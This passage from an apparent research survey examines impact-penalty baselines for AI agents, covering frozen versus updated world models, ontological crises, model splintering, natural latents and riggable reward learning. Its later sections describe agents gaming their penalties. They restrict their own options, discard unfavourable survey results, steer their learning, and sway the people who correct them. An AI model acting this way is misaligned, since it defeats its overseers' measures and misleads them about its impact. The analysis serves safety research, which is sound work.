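A designer can collect the missing data by making the agent pause at random. In a simulator, the designer can also replay an episode up to some step, then make the agent do nothing and record the true baseline. Gao and colleagues used similar replays to compare actions, and found that a trained policy rarely departs from its usual choices. On the household tasks, they drew up to eight new actions from the policy at a randomly chosen step, and in 39 to 60% of cases every one repeated the original. Outside a simulator, nobody can replay the same moment, and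 random pauses are dangerous for an agent that is driving a car, so the designer has to rely on the model where its predictions have the least evidence behind them.

### Frozen and updated world models

If a designer freezes the whole model that computes the baseline, rather than a single figure, the model can still produce baselines for new situations, but those situations may become less and less like its training data. *Rollback* (2026) describes this problem in robotics. Expert demonstrations include few of the collisions that a failing robot causes, so a model trained on them might predict that a block will stay upright when it should topple. The robot's training could then reward the failure as a success.

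Several recent experiments have compared frozen and updated models, although none involved an impact baseline. *OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a small world model to predict the output of computer commands, so that an agent could start planning its next command before the current one finished. It compared a model frozen after 100 steps of policy training with one that kept learning. After 200 steps, the updated model predicted 62.6% of outputs exactly and the frozen one 57.9%. After 500 steps, the figures were 66.5% and 57.4%, and the gap had widened to 9.1 points. Most of that gap came from improvement in the updated model, because the frozen model had started at 59.1% and lost less than 2 points.

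A stable average like this would not be enough to make a frozen model safe for computing baselines. Montgomery and colleagues measured accuracy on commands that the agent ran, but a baseline depends on what would have happened without those commands. A model could get worse at predicting that without changing these figures.

Lu and colleagues tested whether continued model updates explain why agents with weak world models play so well. They froze the models at different points and kept training the policies until training reached one and a half times its usual length. The table shows the final scores in Pong.

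| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Halfway through usual training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| Three quarters of the way through | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At the end of usual training | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Freezing the model ruined DreamerV3, but Simulus scored higher with a frozen model. Freezing earlier was not consistently worse, which suggests that the model becoming outdated was not the only problem. The effect of freezing evidently depends on the agent's design, so a designer can't assume that a result from one system will hold for another.

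Updating the model had more encouraging results in a robotics experiment, though the cause of the improvement is less clear. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy inside a video model of the world, and the real robot then closed a drawer in 62% of attempts. After they updated the video model with about 100 real trajectories for each of four tasks and trained the policy in it, the robot succeeded in 95% of attempts. But it succeeded in 100% when they trained the policy from an image of the actual test scene, without updating the model. Practice on that scene may therefore explain much of the improvement.

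These results suggest a trade-off in how often to update the model. Frequent updates keep it closer to the situations the agent now meets, but each one changes the penalty, and new data from the agent's usual activity may do little to improve predictions about inaction. Freezing the model keeps the penalty stable, but its predictions can be wrong in situations its training data didn't cover. A sensible compromise is to freeze the penalty model between scheduled updates and, where pauses are safe, test it during each interval on real periods of inaction. If its predictions for those periods become less accurate, the designer can move the next update earlier.

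## When the model's categories change

Designers can freeze, recompute or average a baseline only while the old and new models describe the world in the same terms. If the new model tracks only pressure and flow, it has no reservoir level to compare with a frozen baseline of 100. Recomputing the baseline doesn't solve this, because the new model forecasts a pattern of pressures, while the designer's deviation measure penalizes the agent per unit of reservoir level.

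The same problem affects goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls it an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, a programmer wants an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its predictions improve, but it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

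Designers can define goals and baselines by sensor readings, which keep the same format when the agent's model changes. A baseline of "100 on the gauge" still applies whatever theory of water the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for goals, because a reading is only a proxy for what people want and the agent may try to manipulate it. He looks for a way to translate between models instead.

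### A map between two models

De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have different states but the same actions and sensors.

He then looks for two maps. The map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and $\psi$ turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. (De Blanc writes $\psi$ as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) With good maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, let the old model predict, and translate the prediction back. The best maps make such detours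 agree as closely as possible with the direct predictions, so they minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) \Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi\big).$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and is zero when they are identical. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the sensor terms in his printed formula multiply matrices whose sizes don't match.)

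De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search from 10 random starting points and kept the best pair of maps. These maps match each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and $\phi$ sends the new middle cell to the second or third old cell with probability about one half each. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

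De Blanc did not apply his maps to baselines. The calculation that follows is new and uses only his published matrices. Suppose the agent started in the second of the four cells, this starting state is its baseline, and it has not moved. In the five-cell model, $\psi$ sends the baseline to cells 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.014, 0.715 and 0.270. If the agent is in fact in the second of the five cells, its average distance from the baseline is

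$$0.014 \times 1 + 0.715 \times 0 + 0.270 \times 1 = 0.284 \text{ cells}.$$

The agent appears to have moved more than a quarter of a cell, although it stood still. The designer could instead use $\phi$ to translate the agent's present position into the old model. Because $\phi$ sends new cell 2 to old cell 2 with certainty, the deviation is then zero. The table compares the two methods for every position.

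| Agent's cell in the five-cell corridor | Distance from baseline, in new categories | Distance from baseline, in old categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.255 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.743 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 1.742 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.741 | 2 |

Cell 2 is the closest to the baseline by either method, so an agent that only minimised the distance would stay there. A rule that allowed no deviation would wrongly count the agent as having moved if the designer compared positions in the new categories. Comparing in the old categories removes this error but is less precise. An agent that really moves from cell 2 to cell 3 is penalised for only half a cell, and the comparison misses any distinction that the old model lacked.

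The ambiguity arises because an agent in the four-cell model can reach cell 2 by taking one step from the left end or two from the right, but in a five-cell corridor those routes lead to cells 2 and 3. An agent that stored only the label "cell 2" can't tell which of these it is in, but one that also stored what it saw and how it moved can work this out by running that record through the new model. Designers should therefore keep both the baseline and the raw record behind it. The record also provides a starting point from which the new model can recompute the initial inaction baseline.

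Repeated translation makes a baseline less accurate. De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. That holds for the ends of the corridor, and old cell 2 returns to itself with a probability of 0.851. But the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end up as cell 2 or cell 4. After several revisions, a baseline translated each time may retain little information about where the agent began.

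De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it isn't practical for large models. Even with more computing power, the maps would still preserve whatever helps to predict transitions and sensor readings, which may not be what people care about. For example, if the agent's sensors respond the same way to water that seeps into the ground and water that runs into the sea, the best maps may merge the two, although only the water in the ground can still supply a well.

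### Does impact depend on an ontology at all?

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with his colleagues, has argued that an impact is a change in someone's ability to get what they want. He attributes the whole problem to the mistaken assumption that an impact is a change in the state of the world, which leads people to worry about how to describe that state.

1. People change their picture of what the world is made of as they learn. Someone who reads a physics book discovers that steam consists of molecules.
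2. If the size of an impact depended directly on the state of the world, it would depend on some description of that state. The description would either change as people learn or stay fixed.
3. If it changed, people who were confused about what things are made of would also be confused about impact. But imagine having no idea what anything is made of and receiving a \$20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that it would feel just as important as usual.
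4. If the description stayed fixed, an ontological crisis would not affect people's sense of impact. But Turner remembers a crisis of his own in which he no longer knew what was a big deal. His sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended.
5. The ability to get what one wants explains both cases. Learning about particles doesn't usually change what a person can obtain, so the bonus keeps its importance. During a crisis, a person doesn't know whether anything is worth wanting, and so can't tell what would be a loss.

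Turner adds that rearranging stars nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would hardly matter to anyone. He concludes that impact happens to agents, not to the world.

The evidence in steps 3 and 4 is one thought experiment and one person's memory, both about human feelings. They make it plausible that people don't judge impact by physical detail. But step 5 works only if a person's wants survive the change of ontology, and in Turner's own crisis they didn't. He explains the crisis as a failure to connect a new representation of the world with the things he valued, which is the translation problem de Blanc tried to solve. Turner replies that the change of ontology did not itself cause the uncertainty, since the person is unsure whether there is anything to want. But the person became unsure by adopting a new ontology. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion,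 that impact doesn't depend on the ontology once somebody has translated the goals.

People usually manage this translation without a method, by realising that valuable things can be made of parts, but an artificial agent needs a procedure. Naiff and Goel give a formula for attainable utility in which each auxiliary goal is a function $R_i: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns a number to every combination of a state and an action. If the new model replaces the set of states $S$, all these functions are undefined.

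Goals built on learned features have a less visible problem, because they may still produce numbers after their meaning has changed. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues used an auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. Suppose a similar network gives the reservoir agent a feature equal to the water behind the dam divided by 100, and the agent's auxiliary goal is to keep this feature high. An action that lets 20 units seep into the ground for good lowers the value the agent can attain by 0.2. After retraining, the same feature might respond to all the water in the valley, above and below ground, and the action would then leave the attainable value unchanged. Using one version of the network for both the outcome and the baseline doesn't help, because each version is internally consistent but the two define different goals.

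Turner could answer that the auxiliary goals may be random, so a designer can simply draw new ones over the new states. This avoids translation, but it lets the model's categories decide which changes count. Naiff and Goel show that attainable utility and relative reachability both belong to a family of measures of the form

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \sum_{r} w_r\, f\big(V_r(b_t) - V_r(s_t)\big),$$

where $V_r$ is the most that the agent can achieve on goal $r$ and $w_r$ is the weight of that goal. Relative reachability has one goal for each state, namely to reach it, and gives them all equal weight. Suppose a model has three states, in which the reservoir is full, half full or empty, and nobody can refill it. Ignoring discounting, draining it from full to half full removes access to one state in three, so the penalty is 0.33. If a new model distinguishes 100 patterns of flow in the half-full reservoir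 and 100 in the empty one, the agent loses one state in 201 and the penalty falls to 0.005. If the model instead splits the full reservoir into 100 patterns and leaves the other states alone, the penalty rises to 0.98. The forecast for the water is the same in all three models.

### When one category becomes several

Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for cases in which concepts that worked in one model break down in its successor. He describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and the probabilities it assigns. A refined model covers at least the same environments and improves on the old one in some respect, such as accuracy. A map $q$ takes each new environment that corresponds to an old one back to it. A reward function $R^*$ in the new model is then a refactoring of the old reward $R$ if

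$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every environment $e$ to which the map applies.

One of Armstrong's examples is a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. An old model represents colour but not shape, and its reward counts red objects. A new model represents both. As long as every red object is a cube, a reward that counts red objects and one that counts cubes are both refactorings of the old reward. The two rewards give different values if the factory receives a red egg. Armstrong says a refinement splinters the reward when it allows several natural refactorings that are not approximately equal.

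A baseline can splinter in the same way. Once a model includes seepage, the figure of 100 could mean the water behind the dam or all the water in the valley. Extra detail alone does not make the baseline ambiguous. If the new model distinguishes warm water from cold, but every plausible reading of the baseline counts both, the figure of 100 keeps its meaning.

The weak point of this definition is the word "natural". A rule that counts every red object except one particular cube also agrees with the old reward in every case the designer has tested, if the tests never included that cube. Without some way to exclude such rules, every revision would split every baseline into many. Armstrong appeals to simplicity and admits that the terms in his definition are vague.

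The idea is still useful as a warning. Armstrong suggests that an agent should ask people for guidance, or act more cautiously, when its reward splinters. When its baseline splinters, the agent could calculate its penalty under each plausible reading and use the highest until someone chooses a reading. It would then avoid letting water seep away even if seepage is harmless under one reading.

The alarm can fail if each new model inherits its baseline from the one before. Suppose a model that represents only colour moves from a factory where all red objects are cubes to one with red eggs. Its reward still counts red objects because the model has no other feature. A later model adds shape but goes on counting red objects. Both steps seem natural, but comparing the final model with the original training examples shows that "count cubes" would have fitted them equally well. Armstrong therefore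 recommends checking for splintering against the training environment itself. For a baseline, this means returning to the original measurements at every revision, which also avoids the loss of information from repeated translation in the corridor.

Armstrong applies the same reasoning to attainable utility preservation. In familiar situations, an agent that preserves attainable utility also gains little power and causes few side effects. In unfamiliar situations, he argues, these three properties may not occur together. The concept of low impact can then splinter even if each auxiliary goal translates perfectly into the new world model.

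### Variables that survive a change of model

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a translation between two agents' models is certain to exist. The agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. The two agents can also be an old model and its replacement.

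Suppose two gauges stand at opposite ends of the reservoir, with readings $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\Lambda$ be the level in the old model. Wentworth and Lorell require two things of $\Lambda$:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) &= P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) && \text{(mediation)}\\
\Lambda &= f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) && \text{(redundancy).}
\end{aligned}$$

Mediation means that once someone knows the level, one gauge's reading gives no further help in predicting the other's. Redundancy means that either gauge alone is enough to work out the level. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

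Suppose the new model also has a variable, however unfamiliar, that explains everything the gauges have in common. Each gauge alone is enough to determine the level, so the level is part of what they have in common, and the new variable must contain it. The old baseline of 100 therefore has a definite counterpart in the new model, even if that model only has pressures.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition gives this guarantee. The new model might use the first gauge's reading, $X_1$, as its hidden variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about it from $X_2$. So for the level to be a function of every variable the new model could use, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same reasoning, of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

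Real gauges are noisy, so the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether most flips were heads), and repeats the experiment with the same coin. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A baseline with a threshold, such as "the reservoir is above the 80 mark", should likewise translate well except when the level is close to 80.

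The guarantee requires the two models to make the same predictions about the chosen observations. De Blanc's corridor doesn't meet this condition, because an agent at the left end expects to reach the right end in three steps under one model and four under the other. In the reservoir example, the old and new models may predict the same gauge readings for an ordinary month when the agent is working. But if the new model includes a newly discovered leak, they predict different readings for a month in which the agent does nothing. The theorem can therefore support translating the concept of the level, but not reusing the old forecast of what the level would have been.

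The new model can still recompute that forecast and express it as a level if the conditions also hold in the imagined world without the agent, but they might not. If the reservoir would have shrunk to two separate ponds in that world, the two gauges would show different levels, and "the level without the agent" would have no single value.

Natural latents do not always exist. The total water above and below ground isn't one for these gauges, since neither reading reveals the groundwater. The total can matter just as much to the town, but a designer who wants to use it as a baseline can't rely on a future model to contain it, and may need to install wells to measure it. Even where a natural latent exists, someone still has to find it among the new model's variables, and the theorem doesn't make that easier.

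### Discovering possibilities nobody had considered

An old quantity can be hard to express in a new model, and the new model may also contain outcomes that the old one left out. Standard Bayesian updating moves probability between possibilities already in the model, so it doesn't specify how an agent should respond when new ones are added.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the list of states from the available actions and their possible outcomes. Each state specifies the outcome of every action, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight, because each original state splits in two.

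Their central assumption when a new outcome appears is that discovering new states doesn't change a person's choice between two options that differ only in the old ones. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and an assumption that people keep their attitudes to risk, this implies that the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same:

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s')} = \frac{P^{+}(s)}{P^{+}(s')},$$

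where $P$ and $P^+$ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. If a new action splits the old states, a matching assumption preserves the ratio between the total probabilities of their parts. The values of the old outcomes also stay the same.

Suppose the old model predicts that, without the agent, the reservoir would end at 100 with probability 0.75 and at 60 with probability 0.25. The baseline, which is the average, is 90. The agent then realises that the dam could collapse and leave the reservoir empty. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, 100 remains three times as likely as 60, so the average is still 90 if the dam holds. But the rule doesn't set the probability of a collapse, so it doesn't determine the new baseline. If the agent gives a collapse a probability of 0.2, the baseline falls to 72, and with a probability of 0.5 it falls to 45.

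The rule suggests fixing the penalties that changed with the number of flow patterns by dividing each old state's weight among its parts. The full, half-full and empty reservoir then keep a third of the weight each, however many patterns the new model distinguishes within them, and the penalty for draining the reservoir from full to half full stays at 0.33. Karni and Vierø's theorem concerns probabilities and doesn't prove that this is the right way to weight a penalty, but this weighting does prevent extra detail alone from changing the penalty.

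Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that preserving ratios is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although you had already considered both of those possibilities.

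Splitting old possibilities can have the same effect. Someone wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so probably prefers easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She now considers a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before.

The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose the agent has a record of unusually green grass below the dam, but its model treats the grass as irrelevant. It then adopts a model in which water can seep through rock. If green grass is three times as likely when the reservoir is going to fall to 60 as when it is going to stay at 100, the two outcomes become equally likely. Even leaving aside the chance of a collapse, the baseline drops from 90 to 80 without any new observation. If a designer forced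 the agent to keep the old ratio between the two probabilities, the agent would keep the mistake it made by ignoring the grass.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the agent first becomes aware of seepage, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then learns from the grass in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply as artificial, since a person who thinks of the surprise party receives no further evidence that could prompt a second stage of learning. For an artificial agent, however, the two stages can be real operations. An engineer can extend the model with the old ratios intact, record the baseline, run the stored observations through the extended model, and record the baseline again. The difference between the two baselines shows how much of the change came from reinterpreting old evidence, but the agent should act only on the second baseline.

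Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person who becomes aware of something new replaces her whole set of possibilities, so even the old propositions are connected to one another differently. There is then no clear line between beliefs that the discovery affects and beliefs that it leaves alone, so an instruction to "change the baseline as little as possible" has no general meaning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues from related counterexamples that a theory must explain how the set of possibilities changes before it can define a rule for extending beliefs, such as preserving ratios. For a baseline, this means settling what the old states correspond to in the new model before deciding how likely they are.

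Sometimes an old state has no counterpart in the new model. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to discoveries that rule out states a person had thought possible. If the new model implies that water always seeps through this kind of rock, the reservoir could never have stayed at 100 without the agent. Preserving ratios can't help with a state whose probability is now zero. A designer can still use 100 as a target, but it no longer describes something that could have happened if the agent had done nothing.

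## When the agent can influence its own baseline

An agent can change its own baseline in two ways. It can change what would actually happen if it did nothing, for example by weakening a sluice gate so that the reservoir would drain without further action. It can also change the evidence its world model learns from, which changes the model's forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, even though the dam is the same.

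Checking forecasts against reality can expose the second kind of influence but not the first. Once the agent has weakened the gate, the reservoir really would drain, as an accurate model would predict.

### Giving up options it would never use

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong described a less obvious version of the first route. A robot on a grid can move in four directions or wait, and it earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. Its designer uses attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, which earns the robot no reward. If the robot is $n$ steps from the red button and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the attainable value of the auxiliary goal is $\gamma^n$. A step closer therefore incurs a penalty of $\gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^n$ compared with waiting.

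In Armstrong's layout, a short path reaches the blue button in 8 steps. The robot starts 7 squares from the red button, comes within 3 squares of it, and ends 7 squares away again. A long path of 46 steps instead takes the robot as far as 30 squares from the red button. Most of the penalty terms cancel when added up, leaving $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ for the short path and $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ for the long one.

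Now suppose the robot has a free action that stops it from moving south for the next 14 turns. After taking it, the robot could reach the red button soonest by going to the square above, waiting for the restriction to end, and stepping down on turn 15. Restricting itself incurs a one-time penalty of $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}$. After that, walking to the blue button adds no penalty, because the robot could still reach the red button as soon as if it had waited. The table's illustrative values are a discount factor of 0.8, 10 points for the blue button and 1 for the red.

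| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Long path | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block southward moves, then short path | 1.68 | 0.17 | 1.50 |

The robot crosses the same squares in the first and last plans, yet it would give up as much as 0.43 points to restrict itself. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own later choices. The restriction only changes what the penalty counts the robot as able to do. People usually restrict themselves to avoid temptation, like a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, but the robot would never have gone to the red button anyway.

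The starting-state and initial inaction baselines give the robot a similar motive. Both compare it with a robot that stays 7 squares away from the red button. The real robot is penalized at every step that brings it closer than that, which adds up to 1.04 points on the short path. It can't change the baseline, but it could avoid most or all of the penalty by reducing its own measured ability, so that it always needed at least 7 turns to reach the button.

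Armstrong at first considered two possible causes, the stepwise baseline resetting every turn and the penalty including an optimization over the agent's own policies. He concludes that the optimization is responsible. If a penalty depends only on the current state, the previous state and the environment, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximizes one has no reason to restrict its later actions, even when the baseline resets every turn. Attainable utility and relative reachability are different because both measure what the agent could achieve if it tried, which depends on the actions available to it. A penalty that counts changed objects doesn't reward this kind of self-restriction, but it also doesn't detect the lost options that the other two measures were designed to detect.

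Rohin Shah replied that penalties like attainable utility normally produce time-consistent agents. He argues that the example works because the restriction lies outside the formal description of the environment but still affects the penalty. If the designer adds a variable to that description recording whether the robot can move south, the penalty depends on that variable and the agent is formally time-consistent. However, its reward still favours the restricted state, which the designer presumably didn't want. Armstrong concedes much the same in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, describing the two formulations as almost completely equivalent, so he and Shah disagree more about whether to call the agent time-inconsistent than about how it behaves.

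A reader of that post asks whether an agent could have a free action that its model's list of actions leaves out, such as a robot breaking its own legs. For a real robot, breaking a leg is an action, and only an incomplete world model would omit it. But completing the model doesn't remove the problem. If the model used to compute attainable values doesn't represent the broken leg, those values stay the same and the robot gains nothing. Breaking the leg helps the robot only once the model is accurate enough to represent the restriction. More generally, Naiff and Goel note that penalties on an agent's own abilities may miss what it does through other systems.

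### Riggable and influenceable learning

The second route is through what the agent learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that an agent that learns its future values while acting on its present ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Its definitions are for agents that learn a reward function, but they also apply to a learned baseline, since the baseline is part of the reward.

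In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking would earn the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is riggable.

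In an intermediate case, each parent might be equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because if the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent decides which career counts as right.

To state this formally, let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a reward function. Learning is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$, fixed by the environment alone, such that

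$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in but cannot affect which reward is correct there. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, $E\big[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R\big]$, is the same whatever policy it follows from now on. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

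An agent with riggable learning will even give up reward to get the answer it wants. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under either career, the child who knows both answers still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Unriggable learning prevents this kind of waste but allows others. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Both reward functions are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

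Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a board of twelve squares. Money worth 10 to a banker lay one step north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gave both careers equal weight until a parent told it which to pursue, then adopted that first answer. A second agent, which they call counterfactual, used the answer the mother would give if asked. They treated her answer as the correct one and trained each agent 1,000 times.

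| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Score by its own count | Correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

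In the first case, the agent wastes four steps on an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids the question for the same reason. These worlds are small and deliberately simple, so they show that the problems can occur, but not how often a larger agent would run into them.

### A survey of the dam

Suppose the reservoir would end at either 60 or 100 without the agent, and the model assigns these equal probability, so the baseline is 80. An honest survey of the dam would reveal which is true, and the baseline would move to that value. The expected baseline after the survey is $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 100 = 80$, so the agent can't expect to lower its baseline by ordering the survey.

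An agent can influence its own baseline if it chooses which results reach its world model. Suppose the agent passes on a finding of 60 and discards a finding of 100. If the model does not update when a result is missing, the baseline falls to 60 half the time and stays at 80 otherwise, for an average of 70. The baseline is then riggable, and an agent that earns money from released water has a reason to rig it, because half the time it can release another 20 units without penalty.

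A model that accounted for how the agent selected results would not make this mistake, since it would treat a missing report as a finding of 100. The rigging works only if the model's assumption about how the data were selected is wrong. The agent can rig the forecast without hiding any results. If it inspects only the damp parts of the dam and the model treats them as typical, the forecast will fall.

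An agent may be able to influence a baseline without being able to rig it, that is, to shift its expected value. Suppose the agent has two independent survey methods, each equally likely to report 60 or 100, and the first one it uses sets the baseline. The expected baseline is 80 whichever method it uses first. But when the methods would disagree, the agent's choice determines the baseline, and it will choose the method that is easier to use even if the other is right.

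Keeping the average baseline at 80 doesn't make the agent willing to learn, either. Suppose the level ends at 80 and the designer penalizes only losses. As in the earlier case of averaged baselines, an honest survey raises the expected penalty, here from 0 to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 20 = 10$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent will refuse a free and honest survey unless it can use the result to gain more than 10 points. The agent resembles the loss-averse agents that avoid news, although the designer penalizes it only for outcomes and not for changes in its forecast.

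The designer can detect this problem by applying the definition of unriggable learning to the whole penalty, not just to the baseline. Let $R_b(x) = -\max(b - x, 0)$ be the score of a level $x$ against a baseline $b$. An agent that skips the survey is scored by $R_{80}$, and one that orders it is scored on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}R_{60} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{100}$. At a level of 80, these functions equal 0 and −10, so even the honest survey changes the expected reward function. Averaging the penalties instead of the baselines avoids the change, because an agent that skips the survey is then also scored by the second function. This gives the agent a reason to order the survey if it can still adjust the level after hearing the result.

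Averaging the penalties is not enough if the agent knows something that the official baseline does not yet reflect. The gridworld agent that refused to ask its parents was also scored by an even mixture of two reward functions. It knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule did not use this knowledge until it asked. Similarly, an agent whose own instruments already indicate 100 would gain by postponing an official survey, because a level of 80 has a penalty of 10 under the even mixture, and the survey would almost certainly raise that penalty to 20.

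### Freezing the model

Before the agent starts work, the designer can stop training the model that computes the baseline. Selective surveys then can't shift the baseline, because the model no longer learns from them. However, the model's forecast gradually goes out of date.

Freezing the model stops the agent from influencing its parameters, but the agent can still influence its inputs. Suppose the frozen model learned from old data that muddy water below a dam is a sign of a leak. The agent can then lower the forecast by stirring up mud. A model that was still learning might eventually learn that mud no longer predicted a leak, but the frozen model can't. Freezing doesn't help with the sluice gate either, because the frozen model correctly predicts that the reservoir would drain.

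### Learning from data the agent does not control

Armstrong and colleagues propose a more flexible remedy, which they explain using the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. But if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no influence. It can still write a message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

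In general, the designer picks a default policy and uses the reward function the agent would have learned by following it. For the reservoir, the baseline could be the forecast the model would have made if independent inspectors had surveyed the dam on a fixed schedule and filed every result. The agent may still use its own observations, but only as evidence of what those inspectors would have found. Hiding a result of 100 wouldn't lower this baseline, and inspecting the dam honestly would help the agent predict what the baseline is.

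This guarantee assumes that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and updates on them correctly. A trained world model may do neither, and if it misjudges how the data were selected, selective evidence can still mislead it about what the inspectors would have found. Sending real inspectors and training the baseline model only on their reports is safer, but this discards much of the available data, and the inspectors may know little about situations that only the agent has encountered. The inspection schedule also matters, because if the default policy never examines the foundations, the baseline will never reflect a leak there.

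Human oversight makes the remedy harder to apply. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what those people decide. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable baseline must therefore settle much of its definition in advance, including what counts as a survey and who counts as an inspector. This is a serious drawback when the world model is still changing, since people often notice a badly chosen baseline only after the agent has acted on it. For most systems, it seems better to let people correct the baseline, and to record who changed it and why, than to use one that nobody can influence and that may be wrong.

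### Rewarding only some effects

The designer can also let the agent influence the baseline but give it no credit for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into an ordinary part and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example of delicate state. The agent maximizes the effect of its actions on reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part.

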